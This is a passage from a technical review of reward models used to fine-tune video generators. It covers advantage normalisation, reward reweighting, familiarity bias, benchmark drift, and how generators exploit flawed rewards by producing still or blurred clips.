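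*Expand and Prune* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the advantages of clustered rollouts vanish as the spread shrinks. Its formula includes the small constant $\epsilon$:

$$|A_i|\le\frac{\delta\sigma}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

for a rollout within $\delta$ standard deviations $\sigma$ of the mean. The right-hand side approaches zero only when $\sigma$ becomes small compared with $\epsilon$. At any larger spread it is close to $\delta$, however near to one another the raw scores are. For most groups, the account in *Pref-GRPO* is therefore the right one.

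*Pref-GRPO* replaces scores with pairwise comparisons, which removes the dependence on tiny differences in raw scores, but the judge must still be able to detect a real difference. Eight rollouts give 28 pairs. If the judge picked each winner by coin toss, the standard deviation of the rollouts' win shares would typically be about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation would again produce a full update, even though the verdicts were random. Pairwise judges can also favour whichever video appears in a particular position. When Tang and colleagues swapped the order of the two videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its verdict on 79% of 48 pairs without a rubric and 56% with one.

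### Dividing by the largest spread

The LongCat team's denominator, the largest standard deviation in the batch, makes such an update much smaller. If the largest standard deviation is 0.5, the advantages in the example become

$$\frac{-0.0125}{0.5}=-0.025,\qquad \frac{0.0875}{0.5}=+0.175$$

These values are about one-fifteenth as large as before. A group in which one rollout leads by a full point gets values ten times as large as these, so the size of the lead now affects the result.

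The method works only if at least one group in the batch has a wide spread. If the evaluator has saturated on every prompt and the largest standard deviation is 0.04, the same group gets advantages of −0.31 and +2.19, nearly as large as with the standard formula. A single unusual group can also have too much influence. If one badly broken video raises its group's standard deviation to 2, all the other groups in that batch get much smaller updates.

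Score spread within a group is an indirect measure of reliability. An evaluator may rank similar videos correctly by small margins, or give widely different scores for a bad reason. A team that has measured the noise by scoring rollouts twice could give less weight to groups whose spread is no larger than that noise.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also argues that dividing by a group's own standard deviation can greatly overestimate advantages. It recommends leaving out prompts whose rewards vary little, using a reward model that discriminates better, or adjusting the denominator. Leaving out prompts is the simplest option, but it takes a lot of compute for video because the generator must produce the whole group before anyone knows how much the scores vary.

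### Reweighting saturated rewards

Li, Liang and colleagues propose TaRoS (Target-Robust Reward Signaling) for training with several rewards, such as visual quality, motion and text alignment. TaRoS recalculates the weight of each reward for every group of rollouts instead of keeping the weights fixed. This is meant to reduce the influence of rewards that have stopped distinguishing the rollouts.

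It measures how far a reward distinguishes them with Hoyer sparsity, a number between 0 and 1. For a group's scores $\mathbf r=(r_1,\dots,r_G)$,

$$S(\mathbf r)=\frac{\sqrt G-\|\mathbf r\|_1/\|\mathbf r\|_2}{\sqrt G-1}$$

where $\|\mathbf r\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute scores and $\|\mathbf r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all scores are equal, $S$ is 0. If one rollout has a positive score and the others have zero, $S$ is 1.

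TaRoS puts the rewards in order, starting with visual quality, and gives reward $j$ a utility of

$$g_j=h(\bar r_j-\tau_j)+\beta\,\big[S(\mathbf r_j)-S(\mathbf r_{j+1})\big]$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the group's mean score, $\tau_j$ is a threshold, and $h$ is a smooth function such as a sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. The first term is larger when the rollouts already score well on that reward. The second is larger when the reward separates them better than the next reward in the order. For the last reward, $S(\mathbf r_{j+1})$ is set to zero. A softmax turns the utilities into weights that add up to 1, and the weights determine the combined score of each rollout:

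$$w_j=\frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}},\qquad \tilde r_i=\sum_j w_j\,r_{j,i}$$

TaRoS then calculates advantages with the usual formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation. TaRoS can change which reward dominates, but if all the rewards have saturated, the division still scales the remaining differences up to full size.

Hoyer sparsity also seems poorly suited to this task. For positive scores, it depends only on the group size and the coefficient of variation $c$, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

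$$S=\frac{\sqrt G}{\sqrt G-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}\right)$$

Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, as thresholds of around 0.75 suggest. In a group of 16 with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $S$ is only 0.012. Halving the standard deviation reduces $S$ to 0.003. With two rewards, equal first terms and $\beta=0.3$, this would reduce the first reward's weight by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding a constant to every score would also change $S$, although it would not affect the advantages.

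Unless the code rescales the scores first, most of the change in weights must come from the first term, which rises with the mean score. A reward that saturates near the top of its scale gains weight from that term, so the formula doesn't clearly do what Li, Liang and colleagues say it does.

### Larger judges and later saturation

Li, Liang and colleagues compared TaRoS with DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues' version of GRPO, which adds the rewards with fixed weights. When they used DanceGRPO to train Wan2.1-1.3B on VideoReward's scores, the reward levelled off late in training and then repeatedly fell and recovered. With the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, the reward still levelled off, but later. It levelled off later still when they kept that judge and replaced DanceGRPO with TaRoS.

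The curves don't show exactly when saturation began, because they are 50-step averages and the run had only 220 steps. A flat reward could also mean that the generator had stopped improving while the evaluator still worked well. The final VBench totals give a more independent comparison.

| Training method | Evaluator | VBench total |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.58 |
| DanceGRPO | VideoReward | 79.46 |
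| DanceGRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.72 |
| TaRoS | VideoReward | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.90 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.56 |

The best version of TaRoS gains 0.98 points over the original generator and 0.84 over DanceGRPO with the same judge. The original 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 scores 81.46, so TaRoS closes about half of the gap to a generator more than ten times as large. On the larger generator, TaRoS with the 72B judge adds 0.63 points. By VBench's standards these are useful improvements. But with VideoReward, TaRoS gains only 0.26 points over the untrained generator, and the totals come without a margin of error.

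Another experiment in the same paper suggests that results could vary considerably between runs. Li, Liang and colleagues trained the generator with $\beta$ set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and scored the results with VideoReward. The motion scores were 0.36, 0.31 and 0.28, compared with 0.29 for the untrained generator. This variation is larger than the gain they report for TaRoS on the same measure. Most of it is chance if $\beta$ has as little effect as the calculation above suggests. If $\beta$ does cause it, the method is more sensitive to the setting than they conclude.

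In a study with 65 raters, 47.6% of the judgments on motion favoured the trained generator and 18.9% favoured the original, with similar results for visual quality and text alignment. This supports the training as a whole, but the raters did not compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO, so the study doesn't test whether the changing weights helped.

### Making good videos score alike

Reducing the differences between scores is sometimes useful. In the work of Lian and colleagues, annotators marked single videos as pass or fail on physical plausibility and deformed subjects. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on pairs of one pass and one fail only requires the passing video to score higher, so the reward model can still score one passing video much higher than another because of some irrelevant feature. The generator can then learn to exploit that feature.

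Lian and colleagues added pairs in which both videos passed, known as win-ties. If $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for each pair is

$$L=-\mu\log\sigma(\Delta r)-(1-\mu)\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

with $\mu=1$ when the first video passed and the second failed, and $\mu=0.5$ when both passed. In a win-tie, the loss is lowest at $\Delta r=0$, where it is 0.69. It rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.55 for a gap of 3, so training pulls the scores of passing videos together.

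If a group has four failing rollouts that all score 1 and four passing rollouts that score 3, 3, 3 and 7, the advantages are −0.77 for each failure, +0.26 for three of the passes and +2.32 for the fourth. The generator would learn mostly from one video, whose high score may be an error. If all four passes scored 4 instead, each pass would have an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo with reward models based on three versions of the loss. They tested the results with VBench-2.0's human fidelity score, which covers anatomy, clothing and identity, and with VideoReward's motion score.

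| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity after training | Motion score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass–fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pass–fail, pass–pass and fail–fail | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Pass–fail and pass–pass | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The untrained generator had a fidelity score of 0.843 and a motion score of −0.10. Win-ties made a visible difference to the generator even though the reward models were about equally accurate. They also raised fidelity from 0.867 to 0.886 with the "yes" readout, so the benefit doesn't depend on one architecture. About four-fifths of the fidelity gain in the table comes from identity, which is whether a person looks the same throughout the clip. Less movement would make that easier, and VideoReward's motion score can also favour stillness, so the two measures can't rule out that the generator began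 producing less movement.

Another experiment seems to suggest the opposite. When Lian and colleagues added a loss that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail, accuracy hardly changed, but the average score gap between good and bad videos fell from 3.72 to 2.97, and fidelity after training fell from 0.900 to 0.883. They conclude that a reward model needs a large gap. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking every gap by a fifth wouldn't affect training. The added loss more likely changed the order or relative spacing of videos within the same class, which accuracy on pass–fail pairs doesn't measure.

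Once most rollouts pass, a reward model trained with win-ties gives them nearly the same score, as intended, but the standard formula turns whatever differences remain into a full update. Dividing by the largest spread in the batch would reduce this problem as long as some groups still contained failures. Win-ties also require that all passing videos be equally good on the property being judged, and Lian and colleagues recommend them only for such properties. A hand with five normal fingers may simply be correct, but two videos that both follow a prompt well enough to pass can still differ in how well they follow it. A loss that pulls their scores together would teach the reward model to ignore that difference.

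## Bias toward familiar generators and content

A reward model learns from human comparisons of videos that were available when the data was collected. If those videos often flicker or show extra limbs, the model can predict human choices well by detecting such faults. A later generator may rarely make these mistakes, and people then choose between its clips for reasons that the training pairs hardly covered. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* argues that reward models trained on clips from before OpenAI's Sora, which appeared in early 2024, may miss fine detail and changes over longer stretches of time, and may give too much weight to glitches that newer generators already avoid.

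A reward model can also predict human choices by recognising which generator made a clip and giving higher scores to generators that usually win. This works on a benchmark that compares strong generators with weak ones, but not on generators absent from the model's training data.

### Predicting preferences without watching the videos

The generators in VideoGen-RewardBench differ widely in quality, from EasyAnimate v4, which wins 16.8% of its comparisons, to Kling 1.5, which wins 80.9%. To measure how well this shortcut could work, Li, He and colleagues built a predictor that receives only the names of the two generators in a pair. They split the pairs into five parts. For each pair in one part, the predictor picks whichever generator won more often when the two met in the other four parts. Each part is the test set once, so a pair's own label never contributes to its prediction. This matters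 most for GenAI-Bench, where 1,270 pairs with a clear winner are spread over 45 possible match-ups between ten generators. With only about 28 pairs per match-up, a single label could change the prediction.

| Benchmark | Generators | Names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% (UnifiedReward-2.0-8B) |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% (UnifiedReward-Flex-9B) |
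| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% (VideoScore v1 and v1.1) |

The VBench-2.0 row covers 2,494 pairs. On a larger set of 11,029 pairs from the same benchmark, VideoReward gets 56.3%.

These results make an accuracy of 73% weaker evidence that a reward model can judge individual videos. An evaluator that used only the generators' reputations would get 77% on VideoGen-RewardBench, but 50% on a GRPO group, where every rollout comes from the same generator. The results don't prove that reward models use this shortcut, because an evaluator that judged every video on its merits would also prefer the stronger generator most of the time.

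The most informative pairs are upsets, in which the weaker generator made the better video. They make up about 23% of VideoGen-RewardBench, and an evaluator that relied only on the generator's reputation would get all of them wrong. Reporting accuracy on upsets separately would need no new labels.

IsoVRBench allows another check because five of its eight interventions use the same generator for both clips, while the other three use a weaker generator for one clip. The table shows the average accuracy on each kind of intervention for evaluators that rarely tie, counting ties as wrong.

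| Evaluator | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 77.0% |
| PickScore | 62.7% | 81.3% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 61.6% | 79.7% |
| People | 95.0% | 98.7% |

The models' order in one column is nearly the reverse of their order in the other. Part of the gap between the columns comes from the motion tests, which are hard and all use a single generator, but this affects every model. The two UnifiedReward models lead on both VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, yet they are the weakest of these six when the generator stays the same, as it does in GRPO. Only VideoReward does no better when the generators differ. Its training data included no clips from the Wan generators used here, so it could not have learned which of them tend to produce better videos.

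### How a reputation enters a score

Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of the quality it detects in a clip and an offset for the generator that made it:

$$r(x)=q(x)+b_{g(x)}$$

If generator A beats generator B in 80% of the training pairs, and the model can recognise both, it can fit those pairs without detecting any quality at all. With $q=0$, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at

$$b_A-b_B=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx1.39$$

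VideoReward is exposed to this because every one of its training pairs came from two different generators.

To learn such an offset, the model needs some visible trace of the generator. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) reports evidence of such traces in a reward model that scores latents directly, without decoding them into pixels, and was trained only on Wan2.1's output. When tested on deformed bodies in clips from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3, the reward model worked better on noisy latents than on clean ones. The paper attributes this to overfitting to "fingerprints" in the clean latents, which are fine textures and artifacts typical of one generator. Noise hides these but leaves a badly bent arm detectable. The explanation fits the result, although removing the fine textures without adding noise would test it more directly.

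In GRPO, the offset cancels as long as all the rollouts resemble their generator's typical output to the same degree. But if some have textures like those of a generator with a high offset, they score higher for that reason alone, and training reinforces those textures.

### Four generators on VBench-2.0

Li, He and colleagues looked for such offsets in VideoReward. For each of the four generators in VBench-2.0, they compared its win rate according to people with its win rate according to VideoReward. The last column gives the generator's win rate according to IsoVRM-VR, a version of VideoReward that they trained further on pairs like those in IsoVRBench.

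| Generator | In VideoReward's training data, according to Li, He and colleagues | People | VideoReward | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | 64.6% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% | 70.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% | 9.7% |

VideoReward overrates the two generators marked as familiar and underrates the other two. Li, He and colleagues caution that with only four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. That figure assumes each generator is equally likely to be overrated or underrated, and it also counts the reverse pattern.

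A more serious problem with the evidence is that CogVideo isn't one of the 12 generators that *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* lists as sources of VideoReward's training data. Li, He and colleagues appear to have treated VideoGen-RewardBench, which does include CogVideo, as the training data, but it is a separate test set. The training list includes two versions of Kling, though VBench-2.0 uses a third. If CogVideo was unfamiliar, the pattern disappears, because VideoReward overrated one of the three unfamiliar generators by 12.8 points and underrated the other two.

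Random errors may be a simpler explanation for CogVideo's high score. They pull every generator's win rate towards 50%, so a weak generator gains from an inaccurate evaluator whether or not the evaluator has seen its clips. Random errors can't explain Sora's score, because people rank Sora well above average and VideoReward ranks it slightly below average. Something about Sora's clips lowers their scores, possibly their unfamiliarity.

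VideoReward still puts the four generators in the same order as people do, though its bottom two are only 0.2 points apart. IsoVRM-VR also gets the order right but exaggerates the differences. Its win rates differ from the human ones by 12.0 points on average, compared with 9.9 for VideoReward. Yet IsoVRM-VR is more accurate on single pairs, at 63.5% against VideoReward's 56.3%. This is possible because always choosing the stronger generator gives good accuracy but extreme win rates, as the predictor that uses only generator names shows.

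### Older reward models on newer videos

Two papers tested reward models on both the older GenAI-Bench and the newer VideoGen-RewardBench. The table gives accuracy without ties.

| Reward model | Source | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| VideoScore v1 | Li, He and colleagues | 70.4% | 61.1% |
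| VisionReward | *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VisionReward | Li, He and colleagues | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| PickScore | Li, He and colleagues | 74.1% | 62.6% |
| VideoReward | *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| VideoReward | Li, He and colleagues | 69.9% | 73.2% |

In the first row, VideoScore does well on old clips but no better than guessing on new ones. Its training clips lasted one to three seconds, while those in VideoGen-RewardBench last four to six, so some drop is plausible. But Li, He and colleagues measured a drop less than half as large. They also found that PickScore, which was trained on still images, dropped even more than VideoScore. Some of the drop must therefore come from other differences between the benchmarks, such as how close the paired videos are in quality.

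VideoReward's 72.9% on GenAI-Bench comes from its text-alignment head alone, so it doesn't show that the visual and motion scores work on older clips.

The age of a reward model's training clips does not by itself explain how accurate it is on recent videos. On VBench-2.0, the two versions of VideoScore are the most accurate of the nine reward models, at 66.2%, although they were trained on some of the oldest clips, while VideoReward comes last. A reward model can evidently fail on one set of recent videos and do comparatively well on another.

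Lian and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by labelling clips from their own generator and other recent ones in the same way. Their reward model's accuracy on text alignment fell from 79.0% on their own generator's clips to 60.3% on the others. VideoScore and VideoPhy, two reward models not trained on their data, were slightly more accurate on the other generators' clips, so the drop was not simply because those clips were harder. VideoPhy's accuracy was 5.7 points higher on those clips, which put it a fraction of a point above Lian and colleagues' model.

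The result for physical plausibility and deformed bodies was quite different. The paper's model got 78.5% on its own generator and 80.1% on the others, while VideoReward rose from 54.4% to 71.6%. A misshapen hand may look much the same whichever generator made it, while the ways a clip departs from its prompt may vary more. If so, familiarity bias would depend on what is being scored, and a team would need to test each part of a combined reward on new generators.

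### Scores that depend on the subject

A reward model can also favour certain subjects. Li, Liang and colleagues scored 2,000 real stock videos, which a text encoder had sorted by caption into 10 to 20 groups. After the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the coefficient of variation was 55.84 for VideoReward and 3.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These figures must be percentages, since 2,000 scores in that range can't have a standard deviation 55 times their mean. If the mean were 5, the standard deviation would be about 2.8 points for VideoReward and 0.17 for Qwen.

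Li, Liang and colleagues describe these figures once as variation within each group and once as variation across groups, so it isn't clear which they measure. Variation across groups would suggest a preference for certain subjects, if the footage is equally good in all of them. Variation within a group could be useful, because an evaluator has to tell clips of the same subject apart.

The assumption of equal quality is also doubtful for motion. A clip of a lake at dawn may be excellent footage but barely move, and under VideoReward's instructions it should get a low motion score. Li, Liang and colleagues found even more variation on generated clips, but some of it may reflect real differences in quality, because generators are better at some subjects than others.

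A low coefficient also doesn't show that an evaluator is fair. Adding 10 points to all of VideoReward's scores would cut a coefficient of 56% to about 19% without changing the order of any two clips. A judge can also have a low coefficient because it gives nearly every clip the same score, as the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to do in the test by Tang and colleagues. The 72-billion-parameter version must be somewhat sensitive, since training a generator on its scores raised the VBench total, but the iStock test doesn't measure how sensitive it is.

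To distinguish a fair evaluator from an insensitive one, a team could damage some clips of every subject in the same way, then compare how much the average score varies between subjects with how much the damage lowers it. Suppose one evaluator's averages range from 4 to 7 across subjects, and the damage lowers scores by 3 points. Another's averages range from 7.9 to 8.1, but the damage lowers scores by only 0.05 points. The second evaluator has the lower coefficient of variation, but its gap between subjects is four times as large as its drop for visible damage, while the first evaluator's gap and drop are equal.

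An evaluator's preference for certain subjects cancels out within a GRPO group, but a preference about something the prompt leaves open does not. If the prompt asks for a doctor walking down a corridor, the rollouts can differ in the doctor's apparent gender and ethnicity. An evaluator that gives higher scores to one gender or ethnicity will reinforce it, just as LongCat's motion reward could have reinforced certain colours.

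*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tested this kind of bias by training one video generator separately on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, passing gradients from each scorer back through the decoded frames. Training shifted the balance of genders across ethnic groups strongly and systematically, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the scorer. Some rewards increased the existing imbalance, while others substantially reduced it. All three scorers were trained on human choices between images, so knowing that a reward comes from human preferences is not enough to predict the direction of the shift.

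### Fixed evaluators and improving generators

The best evidence that evaluators lose accuracy as generators improve comes from still images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that checks whether images show the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. GenEval finds objects with a detector trained on ordinary photographs and identifies colours with CLIP. When it was released, it agreed with human judgements on 83% of images. Dining tables in the detector's training photographs are usually seen from above with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised such a table from a 2022 generator, but labelled a correct one from a 2025 generator as a bench.

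Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators. The last column below gives calculated GenEval scores, assuming that GenEval misclassifies 13% of correct images and 13% of incorrect ones from every generator.

| Image generator | GenEval score | Human score | Expected with constant 13% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.9 |
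| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 68.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 81.9 |

Kamath and colleagues interpret the growing gap, which reaches 17.7 points for Gemini, as "benchmark drift", a loss of agreement with people as generators change. Much of the gap would arise without any drift. When a generator is usually right, most of an evaluator's errors are rejections of correct images, so a constant error rate widens the gap as generators improve. An error rate of 13%, chosen here to fit the data, reproduces six of the eight scores to within 1.4 points and accounts for about 11 points of Gemini's gap. The unexplained 6.5 points for Gemini and about 4 for Flux suggest that GenEval judges some newer generators less accurately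 than others. This also affects the ranking, where GenEval places Gemini third instead of first as people do.

Another experiment by Kamath and colleagues gives stronger evidence of drift. They used three vision-language models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, to judge whether an image matched its prompt. For each generator, they measured how reliably correct images scored above incorrect ones, a measure that doesn't depend on how many images are correct. Each judge did well on generators released before it and progressively worse on those released afterwards. The decline started later for newer judges, so harder images alone can't explain it. Asking a separate question about each object, attribute and relation in the prompt reduced the decline.

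*EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generators, reports a similar problem with GenEval. Of 227 images that GenEval marked incorrect, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. This suggests that GenEval now rejects many good images, but the audit can't give its overall error rate because it covered only failures and used a model instead of people.

For video, no comparable study has followed one evaluator across several years of generators. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that VBench's measures of subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness have saturated at about 0.97 to 0.99 on modern generators. Their table doesn't fully support this, since Veo 3.1 Fast has only one score in that range. They also found that VBench-2.0's anatomy score separated six generators by 7.7% of its scale, while their own judge's score for human fidelity separated them by 30.4%, although a wider spread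 is useful only if it follows human judgment.

Total scores on VBench are also close. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), a survey, lists 85.06% for Veo 3, 84.28% for Sora and 83.43% for HunyuanVideo. In the human comparisons for VBench-2.0, Sora's win rate was 14 percentage points higher than HunyuanVideo's. This shows that a gap of less than one point on VBench can accompany a clear human preference, but it does not measure drift because the prompts and units differ.

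New video benchmarks can agree well with people. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) compared its automatic scores with human preferences for nine generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and found a rank correlation above 0.9. GenEval also agreed with people when it was new, and its rank correlation with human judgments is still 0.90 across the eight generators in the table. A benchmark can therefore correlate highly with human judgments across generators of very different quality and still score the best ones wrongly.

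### What renewing the test achieves

Renewing a benchmark can mean new prompts, new videos or new human labels, and these solve different problems. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps generating new prompts for image generators and updates their ranking as results come in. The new prompts make it harder to tune a generator to a fixed list. But the same evaluator scores every new image, so its errors persist, as the paper acknowledges.

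Detecting those errors requires videos from current generators and answers that don't come from the evaluator. KwaiVGI's VideoGen-RewardBench is a fixed set of labelled pairs, so extending it to a new generator means paying annotators again. IsoVRBench is cheaper to renew because its pairs need no individual labels, but damage that people could see in an earlier generator's clips may be harder to see in a newer one's.

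New pairs can reproduce the old weakness if they again match strong generators against weak ones, since a generator's reputation would still predict most of the labels. If a team uses the evaluator to train a generator, the new test should pair clips that this generator made for the same prompt. Each round of testing needs about 520 pairs with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 73% to 65%. Correcting such a fall requires retraining or replacing the evaluator.

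## What generators learn from a flawed reward

Most of the evaluator errors described so far appeared in tests on fixed sets of videos. When generators are trained with such an evaluator as the reward, some lose most of the movement in their videos, while others improve even though the reward is far from accurate.

### Higher scores with less motion

Li, Gao and colleagues optimised edits from UniVideo using the composite reward that had failed on their motion ladder. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the editing model with DRaFT-1, which passes the reward's gradient back through the decoder and only the last denoising step. On clips that originally had real movement, motion fell by 61%, while CLIP's measure of how well the frames matched the text rose by 0.05. Across all clips, motion fell by 28%.

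Another experiment left the model unchanged and optimised the starting noise of a single clip. The first 40 steps matched the clip's appearance to a reference edit. During the next 80 steps, only the temporal-consistency term could raise the reward. Motion fell by 55%, CLIP similarity rose from 0.61 to 0.72, and a VLM judge's scores did not reflect the lost motion.

The rise in CLIP similarity is weak evidence that the edits followed their instructions better, because CLIP similarity is one of the terms in the composite reward that the fine-tuning optimized.

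Li, Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned with two other rewards and repeated the comparison on a second generator, CogVideoX-2b. The table shows the change in motion.

| Reward | UniVideo, clips with real movement | CogVideoX-2b, eight clips |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical flow | −35% | −88% |

The optical-flow reward presumably uses the warping error, which is almost zero for a frozen clip. This reward reduced motion in all eight CogVideoX-2b clips, and VideoScore reduced it in seven.

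The composite's opposite effects on the two generators are harder to explain. On CogVideoX-2b, its appearance terms may have outweighed its temporal term, or the clips may have gained jitter, which average optical flow counts as movement. Either way, results on the motion ladder did not predict which reward would do the most damage. The composite did worse than VideoScore on the ladder, but of the two, only VideoScore reduced motion on CogVideoX-2b.

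The samples are also small. For UniVideo, the published sign test has a p-value of 0.016, with every clip with real movement showing an effect in the same direction. Six clips would give $(1/2)^6\approx0.016$, so the 61% seems to be based on about six clips. Li, Gao and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning loop separately for each source video. This shows what a reward encourages on one clip, but ordinary training on thousands of prompts might produce different results.

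A reward that responds to movement can teach a generator to favor smooth movement over correctness. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a study of video generators that solve mazes, Qwen2.5-VL judged whether each video showed a correct solution. It gave high scores to videos of an agent moving smoothly and confidently along a wrong path, and the generator learned to produce them. Learning was stable with a reward that checked the path itself and gave partial credit for each correct stretch.

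### How far the optimiser can go

Best-of-N selection caused no comparable loss of motion when Li, Gao and colleagues applied it to UniVideo edits made with different settings. Selection can only return clips that the generator already produces, and these natural candidates did not resemble the held and frozen copies on the ladder. Suppose a share $p$ of a generator's clips are frozen and the evaluator always scores those highest. The chance that best-of-N returns a frozen clip is

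$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If one clip in 1,000 is frozen, best-of-16 returns a frozen one about 1.6% of the time.

Training repeats the selection on a generator that the previous round has changed. If the generator learned after each round to produce frozen clips at the rate they had been selected, their share would rise from 0.1% to 1.6%, then to 23% and 98%. GRPO changes the generator far less per step, but it takes hundreds of steps. Reward gradients can push clips towards stillness even if the generator never produces a frozen one.

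Gradient-based methods do not always raise the reward more than other methods. *FewStepRL* (2026) compared training methods for generators that use only a few denoising steps. Two gradient-based methods ended slightly below the starting reward of 16.54, possibly because computing gradients for long videos required several numerical simplifications. The most effective method based on group advantages reached 17.93 but did more damage on held-out measures. The damage may therefore depend more on how far the reward rises than on whether the method uses gradients.

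*CoRe* (2026) trained a generator against a frozen reward model that scores latents directly. With no other constraint on training, the videos began to blur around step 15, developed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. Continuing ordinary flow-matching training alongside the reward, as an anchor, prevented the collapse. But over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while VBench's dynamic degree, the share of clips with substantial movement, fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23.

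At step 500, the reward model gave generated latents an average score of 0.753 and real ones 0.554. A team could watch for this problem with little extra work by scoring some real footage throughout training. If the generator's videos start to score higher than the real footage, the team should check whether they are really that good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes such failures to the mismatch between a generator that keeps changing and a reward that stays fixed. It lists motionless clips, blurry frames and oversaturated colours among the known results.

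The usual penalty for moving away from a reference generator may offer only limited protection if the reference is updated often. Li, He and colleagues replaced it every 10 steps in their training runs. A penalty tied to such a recent reference limits how fast the generator changes, but over 300 steps the generator can still move far from where it started. The learning rate also matters, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found it to be the most consequential setting when training generators to predict robot camera footage. Tripling it made the predicted frames measurably less accurate.

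### Adding a counterweight

Training with HPSv3 alone gave the LongCat team static videos, so the team added rewards for motion and text alignment. Whether this discourages a given static clip depends on the weights. Suppose a nearly still rollout has an advantage of +1.2 for visual quality and −0.8 for motion. If both weights are 1, the total is +0.4 and training reinforces the clip. Raising the motion weight to 2 changes the total to −0.4, so training makes such clips less likely.

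The motion reward must also give still clips low scores. In tests on edited clips, VideoReward's motion-quality head gave still clips high scores, so it would be a poor counterweight there. LongCat's motion reward has the same basic design, but the team fine-tuned it on greyscale versions of its own labelled videos. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* includes a visual comparison in which the combined rewards keep the movement that training with HPSv3 alone removes.

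The report includes no human comparison of generators trained with one reward and generators trained with several. Its human evaluation covers only the finished generator, which raters preferred to the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 on motion quality. For videos that start from an image, LongCat scored highest of four generators on visual quality (3.27) but lowest on motion (3.59, against 3.80 for the best). This could be a remaining effect of the visual rewards, but differences in the original training could also explain it.

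Adding rewards can also create new trade-offs. Li, Liang and colleagues trained Wan2.1-1.3B with two or three rewards, using either DanceGRPO's fixed weights or TaRoS's changing weights. They scored the results with VideoReward's three heads and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | LAION aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
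| DanceGRPO, two rewards | 3.493 | 0.297 | −1.409 | 5.233 |
| DanceGRPO, three rewards | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS, two rewards | 3.499 | 0.317 | −1.312 | 5.261 |
| TaRoS, three rewards | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

With three rewards, DanceGRPO raised the text-alignment score by 0.74 and the motion score by 0.01, but lowered the visual-quality score by 0.036. Li, Liang and colleagues attribute the lower visual score to fixed weights. The drop could also be chance, because changing the thresholds in TaRoS moved the same score by 0.04, but the gain in text alignment is much too large to be chance.

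The VBench results show a clearer trade-off. When DanceGRPO used VideoReward, the score for showing the right objects rose from 74.84 to 77.68 and the score for scenes rose from 22.38 to 25.79. But the score for spatial relationships fell from 68.08 to 62.89, and the score for aesthetic quality from 60.92 to 58.99. These losses don't show up in the VBench total, which hardly changed.

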